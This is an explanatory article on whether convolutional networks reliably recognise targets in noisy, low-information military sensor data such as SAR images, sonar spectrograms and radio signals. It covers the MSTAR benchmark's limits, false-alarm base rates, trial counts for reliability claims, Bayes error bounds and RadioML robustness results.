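# Whether convolutional networks perform reliably on noisy, low-information military sensor data

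## Convolutional networks and the sensors that supply their data

A convolutional network (CNN) is a neural network that slides small learned filters across its input and combines their responses into a decision. The input may be a photograph, a radar image, an underwater recording or a stretch of radio signal. Since the 2010s, CNNs have been a standard tool for automatic target recognition (ATR), software that finds objects of military interest in sensor data and identifies their type. On the best-known radar benchmark, they identify the vehicle correctly about 99% of the time. Data from operations are rarely as good. The signal may be faint, the target distant, and the training examples few or mislabelled, so accuracy under those conditions has to be assessed separately.

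### How a convolutional network reaches a decision

A convolution slides a small filter along an input. At each position, it multiplies each filter number by the input number it covers and adds the products. For example, the input 0, 0, 1, 1 might be the brightness along a line that runs from a dark field onto a bright vehicle. With the filter −1, 1, the first position gives (−1 × 0) + (1 × 0) = 0, the second gives (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, and the third gives (−1 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 0. The output is 0, 1, 0, with the 1 marking where the brightness jumps. Much of the appeal of convolution is that the same two filter numbers would detect this jump anywhere on a longer line.

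For images, the filter is a small grid that moves across and down the image. A layer holds dozens of filters, each with its own output map, and each filter in the next layer runs over all those maps at once. Early layers therefore respond to edges and spots, and later layers respond to arrangements of them.

*Modulation Feature Enhancement with a Multi-Stage Attention Network* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that recognises ships by their noise. Leaving aside the attention modules, which reweight the data between layers, its design shows how convolution and pooling fit together. The input is eight rows of 1,024 numbers, each row a spectrum from a different component of the ship's noise. The first layer has 32 filters, each three positions wide and spanning all eight rows, so it needs 32 × 8 × 3 = 768 filter weights. The network sets negative outputs to zero. Pooling then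 keeps the larger number in each neighbouring pair, which halves the length from 1,024 to 512. Two more rounds of convolution and pooling, with 64 filters each, reduce the length to 128, and each remaining number then depends on 22 neighbouring positions of the input. Pooling makes the exact position of a feature matter less, which is useful when a vehicle sits a pixel or two off centre but less desirable when the whole target covers only a few pixels.

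This leaves 64 rows of 128 numbers. Three layers in which every input connects to every output reduce these to twelve scores, one per class. The softmax function turns the scores into shares by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The shares add up to one for any input, including a recording of something that belongs to none of the classes.

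Training sets the weights. The program runs a labelled example through the network and computes a loss, commonly the negative logarithm of the share the network assigned to the correct class. In the three-class case, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The program then uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to lower the loss, moves them all slightly, and repeats the cycle over thousands of examples. In *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer CNN of about 157,000 parameters this way on ship recordings. They used one part of the data to adjust the weights, another to decide when to stop and which version to keep, and the rest for the final score. Because the loss depends only on the share assigned to the correct class, the network can learn to rely on any regularity in the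 training data that lowers it, whether or not that regularity comes from the target.

### What the sensors deliver

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes gathered along a flight path into an image, by day or night and through cloud. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) describes SAR as appealing for military recognition because of this and its long range, although the equipment is large, costly and power-hungry, and its transmissions reveal its position. The image looks like a grainy aerial photograph, but its bright points come from corners and flat plates that send the microwaves straight back, while smooth surfaces that tilt away stay dark. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a small change in viewing angle can alter which points dominate, so images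 of one vehicle type vary more and different types become harder to separate. The grain is speckle, brightness variation caused by interference among many small echoes. The target is also surrounded by clutter, the echoes of grass, trees and buildings. Tall objects can appear to lean over onto the ground in front of them.

Passive sonar listens without sending out sound. A submarine's propeller, engine and pumps make noise, and each type of submarine has its own sound profile that experienced operators can identify, according to *How is sound used to find submarines?*, a page on DOSITS, an educational website about underwater sound. To give a CNN something like an image, software cuts the recording into short slices, measures the energy at each frequency in each slice, and lays the results side by side. This produces a spectrogram, with time along one axis and frequency along the other. In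 one set-up, Soti and colleagues convert five-second clips at 16,000 samples a second, or 80,000 numbers each, into grids of 128 frequency bands by 475 time steps.

Turning propeller blades produce long lines on such a grid. *Ship noise*, a page from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, notes that these lines can identify a ship's size and class, and often the individual vessel. That holds for a large ship passing near the hydrophones. *DeepLofargram* (2019) describes how, at a distance, the lines grow dim and waver under overwhelming ambient noise. Adding up the energy over time brings out a steady line, because its tone stays in one frequency band, but helps much less with a wavering line, which spreads over several bands.

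A thermal infrared camera records the heat that objects radiate. It works at night without revealing its position, and Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf count it among the smaller and cheaper sensors. Brightness in the image depends on temperature and surface material, so the same target can look different at different times. A truck's bonnet glows after a drive, but after a night in a field the truck may hardly differ from the ground. Around dawn and dusk, a vehicle and its surroundings can briefly have the same apparent temperature, and the contrast between them disappears. At long range, the target shrinks to a few warm pixels without an outline.

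Radio receivers record a series of measurements rather than an image. They sample the incoming wave thousands or millions of times a second and store each sample as a pair of numbers that together give the wave's strength and phase. When plotted, the samples look like a jagged trace. The pairs form two rows of numbers, and a CNN can slide its filters along them to recognise the modulation (the way a transmitter imprints data on its carrier wave) or even the individual transmitter. But a slight mismatch between the frequencies of transmitter and receiver makes the measured phase drift steadily, reflections from buildings add delayed copies of the signal, and other transmitters may share the band.

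### Signal and noise in decibels

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is signal power divided by noise power. Engineers express it in decibels (dB) as ten times the base-10 logarithm of that ratio. The signal has 100 times the power of the noise at 20 dB, ten times at 10 dB, and about twice at 3 dB. The two are equal at 0 dB. At negative values the noise is stronger, with ten times the signal's power at −10 dB and 100 times at −20 dB. Because power is proportional to the square of amplitude, the noise's amplitude at −10 dB is only about three times the signal's.

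*From Signals to Evidence* (2026), a paper on passive sonar, includes a target 25 km away at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 dB. This can be less difficult than it sounds, because the SNR depends on the frequency band in which the noise is measured. Suppose the signal is a pure tone and the noise is spread evenly over 128 frequency bands. The whole tone then falls into one band with 1/128 of the noise, so the SNR in that band is 128, or 21 dB. Spectrograms are useful largely because they separate frequencies in this way. The dependence on bandwidth also means that 0 dB may be a much harder problem in one paper than in another.

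Clutter does not fit this scheme well. A hedge returns nearly the same echo on a second pass along the same track, so averaging the two passes does not remove it. Radar engineers therefore quote a separate signal-to-clutter ratio.

### The MSTAR benchmark

Research on recognising vehicles in SAR images relies unusually heavily on one dataset from the 1990s, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory released. According to Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, a radar from Sandia National Laboratories imaged the vehicles at a resolution of one foot, near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. *Light-ResKAN* (2026) lists the ten vehicle types that researchers normally use: two tanks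 (T-62 and T-72), two troop carriers (BTR-60 and BTR-70), an infantry vehicle, a patrol vehicle, a howitzer, an air-defence gun, a truck and a bulldozer.

In the standard test, networks train on images taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below the horizontal) of 17° and are tested on images taken at 15°. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used 3,671 training and 3,203 test images. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf tabulate only fourteen physical vehicles behind these images: three BMP-2 infantry vehicles, three T-72s and one of each of the other eight types. The same fourteen appear in both training and test. Each vehicle has between 228 and 299 training images spread over the full circle of headings, so a typical test image has a training image of the same vehicle that differs by about one degree in heading and two degrees in depression.

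Milligan (2026) notes in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset* that each image shows one object near the centre, with little clutter. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that the public images cover three grass sites, but most come from the same one. They built a larger dataset to replace MSTAR, with 40 vehicle types in five scenes. The standard MSTAR test also has no "none of these" option, and every image in it contains one of ten vehicles. It leaves out objects such as the trees, rocks, fences and buildings in the 1,160 target-like patches that Wise and colleagues extracted from MSTAR's empty scenes.

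Accuracy on this test has been near 99% for several years. Shaya's run with a modern CNN reached 99.1%, compared with 10% for guessing, though a network can identify vehicles partly from the grass around them. The test also varies between papers. Many keep only one BMP-2 and one T-72, which cuts the sets to 2,747 and 2,425 images. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found more than 17 versions of the standard trials in the literature, including those with only three vehicle types, and more than 33 versions of the harder trials.

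Researchers call the easy arrangement the standard operating condition. An extended operating condition is one that departs from it in some deliberate way. Wise and colleagues sort the possible departures into three groups:

- the target: another specimen or version of the same type, a turned turret, an open hatch, added fuel barrels or reactive armour
- the sensing: a different depression angle, or added noise
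- the environment: a different collection, at another place and time

The most familiar extended test keeps the 17° training images but uses real test images taken at steeper angles. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) follows the usual pattern, with test images at 15°, 30° and 45° and only three vehicle types, because MSTAR lacks steep views of most of the others. For other extended tests, researchers alter the standard images by computer. They add artificial noise at 10, 5, 0, −5 and −10 dB, blank out 10 to 50% of the target, or blur the resolution from 0.3 m to as much as 0.7 m. Altering the images isolates the effect of one change, but it requires assuming that the real disturbance resembles the artificial one.

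### Four conditions under one name

"Noisy, low-information data" is a loose phrase, and it runs together conditions that have different causes and different remedies.

Random noise changes from one measurement to the next while the target stays the same. A little noise might turn the four-number input above into 0.3, −0.2, 1.1, 0.8. The filter −1, 1 then gives −0.5, 1.3, −0.3, and the edge still stands out, but much stronger noise would hide it. If the noise in each measurement is independent, averaging ten measurements cuts the noise power tenfold, a gain of 10 dB.

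An image of a target can also be free of noise and still show too little detail. At one-foot resolution, a vehicle seven metres long spans about 23 resolution cells. At three metres it spans two or three, and a tank and a truck may both appear as a short bright smear. Averaging a hundred such images reduces noise but does not restore the missing detail. A finer sensor, a closer approach, a view from another side or the removal of whatever hides part of the vehicle would add information.

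A training set can have too few examples or wrong labels even when every image in it is sharp. Yu and colleagues attribute the shortage of ship recordings to secrecy and the cost of collecting them, and add that a few common classes make up most of the existing recordings. Zhou and colleagues explain that labelling radar data requires expertise, and that weak echoes, partly hidden targets and similar-looking types lead annotators to miss or mislabel objects. More examples or more careful checking of the existing ones would help with these problems, but better hardware on the aircraft would not.

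Sensor data may also be only weakly related to the label. A good radar image can show that a vehicle is a T-72, but not whose it is when both armies in a war drive the same model. Neither a better radar nor more labels would change that. A trained network may still appear to tell the two sides apart if one side's tanks stood on sand in the training images and the other side's on grass, because the ground alone separates them. The ground is then a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in one dataset but has no lasting connection with it. In a milder form of the problem, the image does contain the answer, but the network relies on a correlation that holds within one dataset and, as Zhou and colleagues warn, fails when the operating conditions change.

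All of these problems can occur in a single case. A distant submarine may be so faint that only one or two spectral lines rise above the background, and the navy may have only a handful of recordings of its class, while the commander wants to know whether it intends to attack. The artificial-noise trials on MSTAR change only the noise. They keep the fine resolution, the hundreds of correctly labelled images per type and a question that can be answered from radar data.

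## What reliable performance would mean

A network performs reliably if it keeps errors below a stated limit under stated conditions. A user in the field needs to know how often the network will be wrong in the conditions there, and whether that is rare enough for the purpose. The 99% accuracy that networks reach on MSTAR is an average over ten vehicle types in the open, seen at almost the same angles as in training, so it doesn't measure how often they will be wrong in other conditions.

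### A limit and the conditions it covers

For a radar system that searches for tanks, the limit might be 10% of tanks missed and one false alarm per 100 square kilometres. The conditions might be open country, a resolution of 0.3 m and depression angles from 15° to 45°. If the same system misses half the tanks parked under trees, it is still reliable in open country but unreliable in woodland, so a claim of reliability cannot be checked unless it states the conditions.

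Safety engineers call the stated conditions the operational design domain. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain that a safety claim holds only within that domain. Similarly, the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) repeats the department's principle that a reliable AI system has "explicit, well-defined uses" and is tested within them throughout its life.

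An average score depends on the mix of test cases, so it can hide a condition in which the system fails. Suppose a test has 900 clear images and 100 very noisy ones, and a network gets 99% of the clear images right but only 40% of the noisy ones, for an overall score of 93.1%. If noisy images made up 900 of the next 1,000, the same network would score 45.9%. Calculating accuracy for each vehicle type and then averaging the results gives a rare type the same weight as a common one, but it still mixes clear images with noisy ones. The guidebook therefore includes the question of whether test plans can measure the difference between average and worst-case behaviour.

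Robustness concerns how much performance changes as conditions change. A network whose accuracy falls only from 70% to 68% in heavy noise is robust, but it is still wrong about three times in ten. Another network might stay within a strict error limit in open country but far exceed it at the edge of a wood. That network is reliable within a narrow domain but not robust. Zhou and colleagues list accuracy and robustness as separate criteria for radar recognition, alongside the ability to handle new targets and sensors.

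Calibration is the agreement between a network's stated confidence and how often it is correct. A network that assigns 60% confidence to its answers and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though 40% of its answers are wrong. Researchers therefore measure calibration separately from accuracy. Good calibration helps an operator decide which answers to distrust, but it does not make the answers better.

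### Searching a scene and sorting known targets

According to Zhou and colleagues, Lincoln Laboratory proposed the first radar recognition system of this kind in 1993. It had three stages. A fast screening stage picks out places in a large scene that might hold a target, a closer check discards those that are only clutter, and a classifier identifies what remains. The standard MSTAR test covers only the last stage. The earlier stages examine far more empty ground than targets, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms.

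Suppose software cuts a scene into one million patches, 100 of which contain a target. The network finds 95% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other patches.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No target | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real. The network's accuracy is still 99.0% because nearly all the patches are empty and it classifies nearly all of those correctly. A program that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate and find nothing. The Department of Defense guidebook gives a similar example of a model that always predicts no terrorist attack and is "99.99999 percent accurate but useless".

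Recall and precision are more informative measures. Recall is the share of real targets that the network finds, here 95%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, here 0.94%. Raising the score needed to trigger an alarm usually improves precision but lowers recall. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, but the guidebook objects that this weights them equally, which few commanders would do.

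Whether a precision of 0.94% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. At ten seconds a patch, an analyst could check all the alarms in about 28 hours, compared with about 2,800 hours for the whole scene, but would miss the five targets the network didn't flag. If the alarms triggered a weapon directly, more than 99 in 100 would be false. For half the alarms to be real while the network still finds 95 targets, its false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,000, a hundred times lower than it is.

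A network with the same two rates has an easier job when every object is already known to be a military vehicle and 500 are tanks and 500 are trucks. It labels 95% of the tanks as tanks and mistakes 1% of the trucks for tanks, which gives 475 correct tank labels and five wrong ones, or a precision of 99%. The difference in precision comes entirely from the proportion of targets in the data, so a high score at sorting known vehicles does not show that the same network can search for them.

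A second check on each alarm helps. If it kept 95% of the real targets and rejected 99% of the false alarms, about 90 real targets and 100 false alarms would remain. But the false alarms that reach the second check are the patches that looked most like targets, so a rejection rate measured on ordinary empty ground would probably overstate how many of them the check would reject.

### How many trials a claim needs

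If a network's true error rate is 1%, it has a 0.99 chance of getting one trial right and a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, chance of getting 300 independent trials right in a row. A higher error rate would make such a run even less likely. At least 299 trials without an error are therefore needed to support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

The number of error-free trials needed is roughly three divided by the error limit. A limit of 0.1% needs about 3,000 trials without an error, and a false-alarm limit of one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 empty patches without a false alarm. A single error does not rule out the claim, but it requires more trials. For the 1% limit, the tester needs 473 trials if one goes wrong and 628 if two do.

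These numbers apply to each condition that has its own reliability claim. Four kinds of terrain and three ranges make twelve combinations, which would need 3,600 trials at 300 each. Spreading only 300 trials evenly across them would leave 25 per combination. Twenty-five trials without an error rule out only error rates above about 11%, so a network could pass the whole test and still have a serious weakness at, for example, long range in woodland.

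The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, so that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. Repeated images of one vehicle break this assumption. If a T-72 has an unusual fuel drum that leads the network to misclassify it, the same error may recur in image after image. A hundred images of that tank therefore provide much less evidence about how the network will perform on other tanks than about how it performs on that one.

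Statisticians estimate how many independent trials a set of images is equivalent to with the formula *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of images, *m* is the number per vehicle and *ρ* is the correlation between errors on two images of the same vehicle. The larger version of the standard MSTAR test has 3,203 images of fourteen vehicles, or about 229 each. If *ρ* were 0.1, those images would be equivalent to about 135 independent trials. If *ρ* were 1, meaning that the network got either every image of a vehicle right or every one wrong, they would be equivalent to fourteen. Fourteen trials without an error rule out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about 19%.

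Even that overstates the evidence from MSTAR, because the network was trained on the same fourteen vehicles. Sonar tests have a related problem when clips from one vessel appear in both the training and test data. To support a claim about new vehicles or vessels, the tester has to count the individual vehicles or vessels that were left out of training.

### What US test guidance requires

The Department of Defense's *Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems and focuses on networks that learn from labelled examples. It requires a test set that developers never see. This set must represent operational conditions, allow for erroneous inputs and include examples unlike the training data. Testers must also gather evidence across the full range of conditions in which the system will operate.

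"Independent" in the manual means separate from the developers and from their data. The manual forbids the independent set and the training set from sharing any instance, but new images of a vehicle already in the training set are not shared instances, so the MSTAR test images would meet that rule. The requirement for unfamiliar examples is stricter, and testers could use it to insist on new vehicles.

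The manual requires test plans to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, along with others suited to the mission, but leaves the required figures to each programme. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) likewise sets no minimum for precision or recall, because the acceptable balance between missed targets and false alarms differs between missions. That is sensible, but a programme can follow the guidance and still set a weak requirement. The guidebook lists untestable and poorly defined requirements among the main difficulties in testing systems that act without continuous human control. It criticises one common requirement, "detects targets as well as humans", because the wording does not specify whether the comparison is with the best human or the average one, or with people at their peak or on an ordinary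 day.

The guidance may change. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Pentagon's operational test office promised to overhaul test policy and manuals while keeping rigorous statistical analysis. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe a new Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by law, and argue that the Pentagon's capacity for evaluation has not kept pace with its adoption of AI. They write mainly about generative models, but the board's power covers testing in general, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit office, includes automatic target recognition among the Pentagon uses of AI it examined.

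### The case against convolutional networks

The argument that CNNs cannot perform reliably on operational sensor data has four premises:

1. Operational data often carry little information about the question.
2. CNNs learn whatever separates the classes in the training set, whether or not it comes from the target.
3. Operational conditions differ from those in training.
4. The network does not signal its failures.

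If the data don't contain enough information to identify the target, any classifier will make errors, and replacing the CNN would not help. Learning the wrong feature and meeting new conditions cause most of their errors in combination, because a spurious cue works until conditions change, while a network that has learned the target's shape may still work afterward. Silent failure adds no errors, but it prevents the operator from catching those that occur. All four problems are matters of degree, so the argument can hold for a distant submarine but not for a nearby ship.

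To test whether the data carry too little information, researchers can simulate signals whose statistics they know exactly and calculate the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach. If a network's error rate is already close to that limit, it can't improve much. Nobody knows the limit for real recordings, but comparing the network with a trained operator provides a partial check. If the operator can identify a target that the network got wrong from the same data, the data contained enough information and the network failed to use it. If the operator also fails, the data may still contain enough information, since a network may detect patterns that people cannot.

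The way networks are trained supports the claim that they learn whatever separates the classes in the training set. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, developers usually do not know in advance which relationships in the data will be most predictive. One way to test for background cues is to cut the target out of every image and train a network on what remains. With ten equally common vehicle types, accuracy well above 10% would show that the background helps identify the vehicle. A network trained on whole images might still not rely on those cues. To find out, researchers have to place the same vehicle on different ground and see whether the network's answer changes.

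Conditions in use nearly always differ from those in training, so reliability depends on how much accuracy the network loses as a result. Hodge and colleagues observe that developers often assume that training, test and operational data all come from the same distribution. A fair test moves the network to a new site but keeps the vehicles and the sensor the same. If accuracy falls, the network may have failed because the site changed, or the new site may simply be harder, with more trees or weaker echoes. Training a second network on images from the new site can separate these explanations. If the second network does well on unseen images from that site, the first one failed because of the shift, and more varied training data might have prevented it.

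A claim of reliability covers only inputs within the system's design domain, including rare ones. Hodge and colleagues use the example of a traffic-sign reader built for Europe. Misreading a Chinese sign would not count against its reliability, because such signs are outside its domain, but misreading a rare European sign would, even if the training data included only a few images of it. The military equivalent of the rare sign might be an uncommon version of a tank that the system is supposed to recognise.

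A network's confidence scores can warn of errors only if they tend to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Suppose a network makes 100 errors on 1,000 images, and an operator takes over the 200 images with the lowest confidence. If confidence is unrelated to the errors, about 20 of them will be among those 200, and the error rate on the remaining 800 will still be about 10%. If 90 of the errors are among the 200, the rate on the rest falls to 1.25%. The test has to include unfamiliar vehicles and scenes, because a network can assign appropriately low confidence to a blurred T-72 and still label a tractor as a T-72 with full confidence.

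## How noise limits any classifier

Noise makes some errors unavoidable. If a tank and a truck can produce the same reading, any classifier must give both the same answer and will be wrong about one of them. The Bayes error is the error rate that remains when a classifier gives the most probable answer to every reading. *Testing General Relativity Through Gravitational Wave Classification* (2026) defines it as the average, over all readings *x*, of 1 − max P(*y* | *x*), where P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that an object with reading *x* belongs to class *y*. If 70% of the objects that produce a reading are tanks and 30% are trucks, the best answer is "tank", and it is wrong 30% of the time.

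### Two classes and one reading

Suppose a sensor records a single number for each vehicle. Without noise, every truck would read 0 and every tank would read *d*. Trucks and tanks are equally common, and the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. The best rule is to answer "tank" when the reading is above the midpoint, *d*/2, and "truck" when it is below, because that is the more likely vehicle in each case. The rule gets a truck wrong when the noise exceeds *d*/2, which is *d*/(2*s*) standard deviations. The probability of this error is the area under the standard normal curve beyond *d*/(2*s*), and by symmetry it is the same for tanks.

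No other threshold has a lower average error rate than the midpoint. When *d* equals *s*, the midpoint gives an error rate of 30.9%. Placing the threshold three-quarters of the way from the truck mean to the tank mean cuts the error rate on trucks to 22.7% but raises the rate on tanks to 40.1%, for an average of 31.4%.

| *d*/*s* | SNR | Least error, one reading | Least error, average of 16 readings |
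|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 dB | 2.3% | practically 0 |
| 1 | −6 dB | 31% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | −18 dB | 45% | 31% |

The SNR in the table is the squared distance from each class to the midpoint, divided by the noise variance *s*². Averaging 16 independent readings divides the standard deviation of the noise by four, the square root of 16. If *d*/*s* starts at 1, this raises it to 4 and cuts the lowest possible error from 31% to 2.3%. If *d*/*s* starts at 0.25, reaching 2.3% takes 256 readings.

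Averaging helps less with clutter, because the readings share some of it. If the noise in any two readings has a correlation of 0.1, averaging 16 readings cuts the error from 31% to only about 10%. No number of readings would bring it below about 6%.

The Bayes error counts both kinds of mistake equally, which suits sorting vehicles better than searching for them. A signal strong enough for sorting may be too weak for a search, where false alarms must be rare. *Everything you always wanted to know about matched filters* (2021) describes the usual alternative, the Neyman-Pearson approach, which sets a limit on the false-alarm rate and finds as many targets as possible within it. With *d*/*s* = 4 and a limit of 1%, the best detector finds 95% of the tanks. If the limit is one false alarm in 10,000, roughly what the million-patch search in the previous section needed, it finds 61%. With *d*/*s*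 = 1, it finds 9% and 0.3% at those limits.

*The interplay of signal-to-noise ratio and variance misspecification in Gaussian mixtures* (2026) proves a similar limit for any number of classes, when the classes are equally common and each has one fixed pattern. With *K* classes, even the best classifier has an error rate of at least 1 − 1/*K* − ½√SNR. For two classes with *d*/*s* = 0.25, the formula gives 43.75%, slightly below the exact value of 45%. As the SNR approaches zero, the last term disappears and the best possible classifier does no better than guessing.

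The limit is much harder to calculate for real recordings because it depends on how thousands of numbers vary together in each class. *Testing General Relativity Through Gravitational Wave Classification* describes an exact calculation as infeasible even for inputs of 500 numbers. Two classes that overlap heavily in any one measurement may also separate cleanly when a classifier combines several. Researchers can still put an upper bound on the unavoidable error, or Bayes error, because it cannot exceed the error rate of any existing classifier. If one method is right 84% of the time, the Bayes error is at most 16%, apart from sampling error in the test. A network that scores 76% on the same data is therefore making some avoidable mistakes.

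### Why processing cannot restore lost information

Software that sharpens, enlarges or denoises a recording computes its output from that recording. The software and a classifier that works on its output therefore together form a classifier of the original recording, and their error rate cannot be lower than the Bayes error. If a tank and a truck both produce a reading of 7.3, the software gives the same output for both.

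Processing can still help a classifier that performs worse than the limit allows. A spectrogram, for instance, makes a tone in a sonar recording easier for a small network to find, although it adds no information. A denoising network trained on thousands of sharp tank images may draw a turret onto a blurred shape, but the turret comes from the training images, so the network will also draw it onto a truck whose blurred image is the same. A second sensor, a longer recording or knowledge of which vehicles operate in the area can lower the limit itself, because each gives the classifier new information.

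Even without noise, a signal can lack the information needed to classify it. In *Mixture-of-Experts Transformer for Automatic Modulation Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe an example from simulated radio broadcasts. AM signals carry sound by varying the strength of a wave, and FM signals by varying its frequency. When the sound goes silent, both become an unvarying wave, and a classifier that receives only the silent stretch can only guess between them. Even at an SNR of 12 dB, the paper's network recognises fewer than half of the FM signals and labels many of the rest as AM.

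### Radio signals as a test case

A receiver must identify an intercepted signal's type of modulation before it can extract the message. Most research on this problem uses RadioML, a family of simulated datasets that grew out of work by O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016) in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*. They found that a CNN working on raw samples was much better than classifiers using expert-designed features when the signal was weak.

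The most common version, RadioML 2016.10a, has 220,000 signals, with 1,000 for each combination of 11 modulation types and 20 SNRs, from −20 to +18 dB in steps of 2 dB. Each signal is only 128 samples long. The simulation adds noise, fading from delayed copies of the signal, and small frequency and timing errors. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 9.1%. Because the SNR of every signal is known, researchers can measure how accuracy changes with noise while the modulation types stay the same.

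Two of the modulation types, BPSK and QPSK, show why noise makes classification so difficult. BPSK sends a message by switching the wave between two opposite phases, and QPSK uses four phases a quarter-turn apart. Over a random message the phases cancel in both, so averaging the samples does not distinguish them. Squaring each sample doubles its phase, so BPSK's two phases coincide and add up, while QPSK's four become two opposite phases and still cancel. The average of the squared samples therefore distinguishes the two types, but squaring also amplifies the noise relative to a weak signal.

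With 128 samples and a known reference phase, this average has a *d*/*s* of about 1 at −10 dB and about 0.1 at −20 dB. A classifier using only this average would be wrong about 30% of the time at −10 dB and 48% at −20 dB. To match its −10 dB accuracy at −20 dB, it would need about 100 times as many samples, whereas a detector looking for a signal of known shape would need only ten times as many. Separating QPSK from a type with eight phases involves raising the samples to the fourth power, so the same 10 dB loss requires roughly 10,000 times as many samples.

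### A convolutional network against hand-designed statistics

*Deep Meets Classical* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a small CNN with classifiers that use averages of this kind. The CNN had about 198,000 weights and received the 128 raw samples of each signal. The other classifiers received 16 numbers per signal, including averages of its second, fourth and sixth powers and statistics of its strength, phase and frequency. All the classifiers used the same training set of about 22,000 signals and the same test set of 44,000.

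At SNRs of 0 dB and below, the CNN classified 33.6% of signals correctly, compared with 24.1% for the best of the other classifiers. At 6 dB and above, the CNN scored 76.2%, below the best alternative's 84.3%. Over the whole range, the CNN scored 52.7%, about two percentage points more than the best alternative. Below about −10 dB, every method's accuracy was close to chance.

The low-SNR average of 33.6% combines very different results. If accuracy was at the guessing level from −20 to −12 dB, the CNN must have averaged about 54% over the six levels from −10 to 0 dB. The CNN would be much more accurate than 33.6% in a receiver that only picks up signals near 0 dB, but almost useless in one that works at −15 dB.

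Noise also explains few of the errors on strong signals. The published averages imply that the CNN scored about 75% at 2 and 4 dB, nearly the same as its 76.2% from 6 to 18 dB, even though the noise power falls by a factor of 25 between 4 and 18 dB. At least eight percentage points of the error were avoidable, because the hand-designed statistics reached 84.3% on the same signals.

Even at 18 dB, the errors were concentrated in two pairs of signal types: AM and FM, and QAM16 and QAM64. Silence in the audio makes some errors between AM and FM unavoidable. QAM16 and QAM64 use 16 and 64 combinations of strength and phase, which form similar grids, and 128 samples contain only a few symbols to tell the grids apart by.

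Yin and colleagues also combined the CNN's output with that of a decision-tree classifier. The combination scored 55.8% overall, and its results followed the CNN's on weak signals and the trees' on strong ones. The two methods therefore picked up partly different information, and neither used all of it. The CNN's confidence roughly matched its accuracy on average, but less closely within the low and high ranges taken separately.

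### Disturbances absent from training

Yin and colleagues then altered the test signals without retraining the classifiers.

| Change to the test signals | CNN | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 49.6% |
| Sampling rate off by 1% | 45.0% | 46.0% |
| Fading, with one delayed copy at 0.3 of the amplitude | 40.9% | 46.9% |
| Added noise at a quarter of the carrier power | 44.8% | 39.8% |
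| Added noise at half the carrier power | 35.1% | 32.5% |
| Smaller carrier-frequency error | 36.4% | 31.2% |
| Larger carrier-frequency error | 31.0% | 31.0% |

Added noise removes information, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Noise at half the signal's power would lower an 18 dB signal to about 3 dB, where the CNN normally scored about 75%. Signals that were already very noisy would change little. If the lower SNR were the only cause, overall accuracy would probably have stayed above 40% instead of falling to 35.1%. The added noise may also have differed from the noise in training.

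A frequency error is different because it removes almost no information. Given the size of the error, a receiver could undo the resulting phase drift. In practice it has to estimate the error from the same noisy samples, which is difficult when the signal is weak but much easier when it is strong, so a large part of the fall to 31.0% comes from the training. The decision trees did no better, and combining the two classifiers raised accuracy only to 32.1%.

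All the signals were synthetic, and these tests varied one disturbance at a time. Signals from a real receiver might combine several, along with interference from other transmitters.

### Better results on the same signals

Yin and colleagues used only 100 training signals for each combination of modulation type and SNR because they wanted the whole system to train on one processor core. Wang and colleagues used 600, and a CNN with half as many weights averaged 57.1% accuracy. Wang and colleagues' own network, which adds a transformer to convolutional layers, averaged 63.7%, but it had little advantage over the others below −10 dB.

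The same network reached 93.5% accuracy at its best SNR. FM signals make up one in eleven of the dataset, so misclassifying more than half of them lowers accuracy by at least 4.5 percentage points. That would account for most of the 6.5% error, and part of that error is unavoidable because the audio contains silence.

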